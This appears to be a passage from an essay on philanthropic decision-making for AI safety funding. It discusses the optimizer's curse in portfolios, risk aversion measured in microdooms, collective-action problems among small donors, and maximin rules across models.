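The optimizer's curse still applies to a portfolio. If a funder backs the top three of the ten equal agendas, the estimates for those three are typically about five times too high. A portfolio does protect against shared causes of failure if its agendas depend on different assumptions. One team at Coefficient Giving plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across a range of dates.

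### Risk-averse funders

Karnofsky's adjustment marks down uncertain estimates to correct the expected value itself, so even a funder who is happy to take risks should make it.

Risk aversion is a preference for a surer result over a gamble with a higher average. It should not change how a funder chooses between grants that affect only whether a catastrophe happens, if that is all the funder cares about. Suppose agenda A would certainly lower the risk by 100 microdooms, while agenda B has a 1% chance of lowering it by 20,000 and otherwise does nothing. B lowers the risk by 200 microdooms on average, so catastrophe is less likely if the funder chooses B. Since the only final outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, the funder should choose B however much it dislikes risk.

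The same funder may feel very differently about its own contribution. With $5 million, it could buy malaria nets that would almost certainly save about 1,000 lives. If an alignment grant of the same size would avert one microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people, it would save eight times as many lives on average but almost certainly change nothing. If the funder values its contribution by the square root of the lives it saves, a common way to represent risk aversion, the nets have a value of 31.6 and the grant 0.09. The grant would have to avert about 350 microdooms to match the nets.

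Wanting to make a difference, though understandable, works badly as a motive when many people share it. If 10,000 donors could each avert one microdoom but all decide the chance is too small to bother with, together they leave one percentage point of risk in place.

Some funders may prefer to avoid averages because they don't trust any one set of probabilities. They can instead assess each agenda under several models and choose the one whose worst result is best. Coverage Critic advises looking for opportunities that seem promising under many different models, and this rule takes that advice to an extreme. It would choose an agenda that averts 11 microdooms under every model over one that averts 10 under the most pessimistic model and 1,000 under all the others. A funder would do better to use the pessimistic model to rule out agendas that might do serious harm, and to compare the rest by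 their adjusted estimates.
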